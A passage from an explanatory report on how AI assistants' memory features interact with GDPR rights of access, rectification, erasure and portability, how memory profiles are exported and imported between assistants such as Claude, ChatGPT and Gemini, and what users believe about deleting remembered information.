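Deleting a fact and everything derived from it requires every entry, summary and agent's note to list the messages and entries it came from. Claude's older memory handled part of this by updating its summary after a deletion. The confirmation sent to the user should not repeat the deleted fact, as in "Deleted one chat and two entries; logs expire on 3 July".

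### The four rights under the GDPR

The GDPR gives people rights of access, rectification, erasure and portability, and a company normally has a month to respond to a request.

The right of access entitles people to a copy of their personal data and to know why it is used, who receives it and how long it is due to be kept. The right also covers inferred entries, so a summary that leaves out details doesn't fully answer a request. Claude's data export includes memory entries, but ChatGPT's apparently stopped including them by September 2026, as Zaman and Hoque found. OpenAI could still supply them in response to a formal request.

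The right to rectification lets people correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data. A profile entry such as "is vegetarian" is easy to correct, but "fears for their job" is closer to an opinion. A company that refuses to change such an entry might have to add the user's own statement instead. Google accepts correction requests through its help center and from a menu under each Gemini response.

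The right to erasure applies, for example, when the company no longer needs the data, or when the user withdraws consent and the company has no other legal basis. The GDPR doesn't explicitly require a company to delete inferences along with the data they came from. But "Has a chronic illness" is itself health data, so if the company relied on consent for it and the user withdraws that consent, the company should delete the inference as well as the record of the fever. The company must also notify anyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The manager has the same rights over the entry about them, but is unlikely to know it exists.

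The narrower right to portability lets people take the data they "provided" to another company in a machine-readable format, but only where the first company relies on consent or a contract to process it. In guidelines revised in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities decided that "provided" data includes observed data, such as a search history or the heart rate from a fitness tracker, but excludes inferred data, such as a credit score or an assessment of someone's health. The person with the fever could therefore take "Has had a fever for three weeks" and "Asked for a vegetarian dinner" to another assistant, but would have no right to take "Has a chronic illness", even though they could demand to see it. A company can apply this rule only if it has recorded which entries are inferred.

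Google's notice shows how hard it can be for users to know which rights they have. It gives consent as the legal basis for Gemini's memory feature, but legitimate interests as the basis for using past conversations to make answers more relevant. The right to portability covers data processed on the basis of consent but not legitimate interests, where users have a right to object instead.

### Moving a profile to another assistant

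The import tools of 2026 do not apply the distinction that the regulators drew. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* supplies a prompt for the user to paste into their old assistant. The prompt requests every stored memory and anything else the assistant has learned about the user, in the user's own words where possible. Each entry has its content and, if available, a date, but no field for its source or for whether it was stated or inferred.

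The user then pastes the result into Claude, which extracts key information and stores it as new entries. If the old assistant guessed that the user "has a chronic illness", the new one could easily treat this as something the user said, because the user submitted the text. It remains an inference unless the user has read it and agrees with it. Its legal position may also change, since an inference that the old company had no duty to hand over is arguably data that the user has "provided" to the new one.

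*A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) makes a similar point about Google's demonstration of its import tool, in which the pasted text describes itself as "a durable synthesis". Gaertner argues that such a log contains more of what a system inferred people meant than of what they said. This seems too strong for ChatGPT's older saved memories, since Dash and colleagues found that most of them were stated directly in users' messages. It may better describe the prose profiles that software writes from months of chats.

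The copy may also be incomplete. In Jarin and colleagues' audit, ChatGPT left out much of what it remembered when it answered a general question. Anthropic's prompt is much more detailed and ends with a request for the old assistant to confirm that the list is complete, but this isn't an independent check because the same model writes the confirmation.

Google also lets people upload a ZIP file of their old chats. This preserves the original messages, so someone could check whether an entry was stated or inferred, but it also transfers to Google everything the user wrote about other people. Google may use imported memories and chats to train its models. The tools launched in March 2026, but not in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland. Memory import has since become available in the UK, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*.

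A few more fields would preserve the distinction:

```
entry:      Is vegetarian
kind:       inferred
source:     "suggest a vegetarian dinner", 3 June
confirmed:  no
```

The user could then reject the guess before importing it, and the new assistant could ask about it or leave it out. Deleting an entry would still take two requests, because removing it from one company's profile doesn't change the copy at the other.

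### What users believe about deletion

Two beliefs about memory from Zhang and colleagues' 2025 interviews could discourage people from deleting entries. Someone who thinks memory ends with the chat has no reason to delete an entry, and someone who thinks chats become training data may see no point in it. Other participants, often with some technical knowledge, thought that software summarizes chats or selects what to keep, which is closest to how ChatGPT's memory works. The rest said they didn't know, and even an AI researcher in the study had never used the feature.

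Some people make the opposite mistake and expect the assistant to have a memory it lacks. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a user who asked a model to repeat an instruction from an earlier session, and another who expected it to remember code they had "worked on" together. Their expectation would be reasonable in a product that can search old chats, so a user who learned how memory works in one assistant may be wrong about another.

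One participant in Zhang and colleagues' study knew how to delete a memory but doubted that the company would remove it from its database. Another had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it. Participants also wanted control over inferences. One asked to see and delete what the system had inferred, and another wanted to know how confident the system was in its inferences. Most participants were students or highly educated, so people in general may know less about the controls.

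Xu and colleagues found similar doubts in their survey of people who had wanted an assistant to forget something. Some had deleted information or asked the assistant to forget it several times and still weren't sure it was gone. Others did nothing because they didn't know what would work. Some worried that the information still existed, not that the assistant would mention it again, so telling it "Don't mention this again" would not address their concern.
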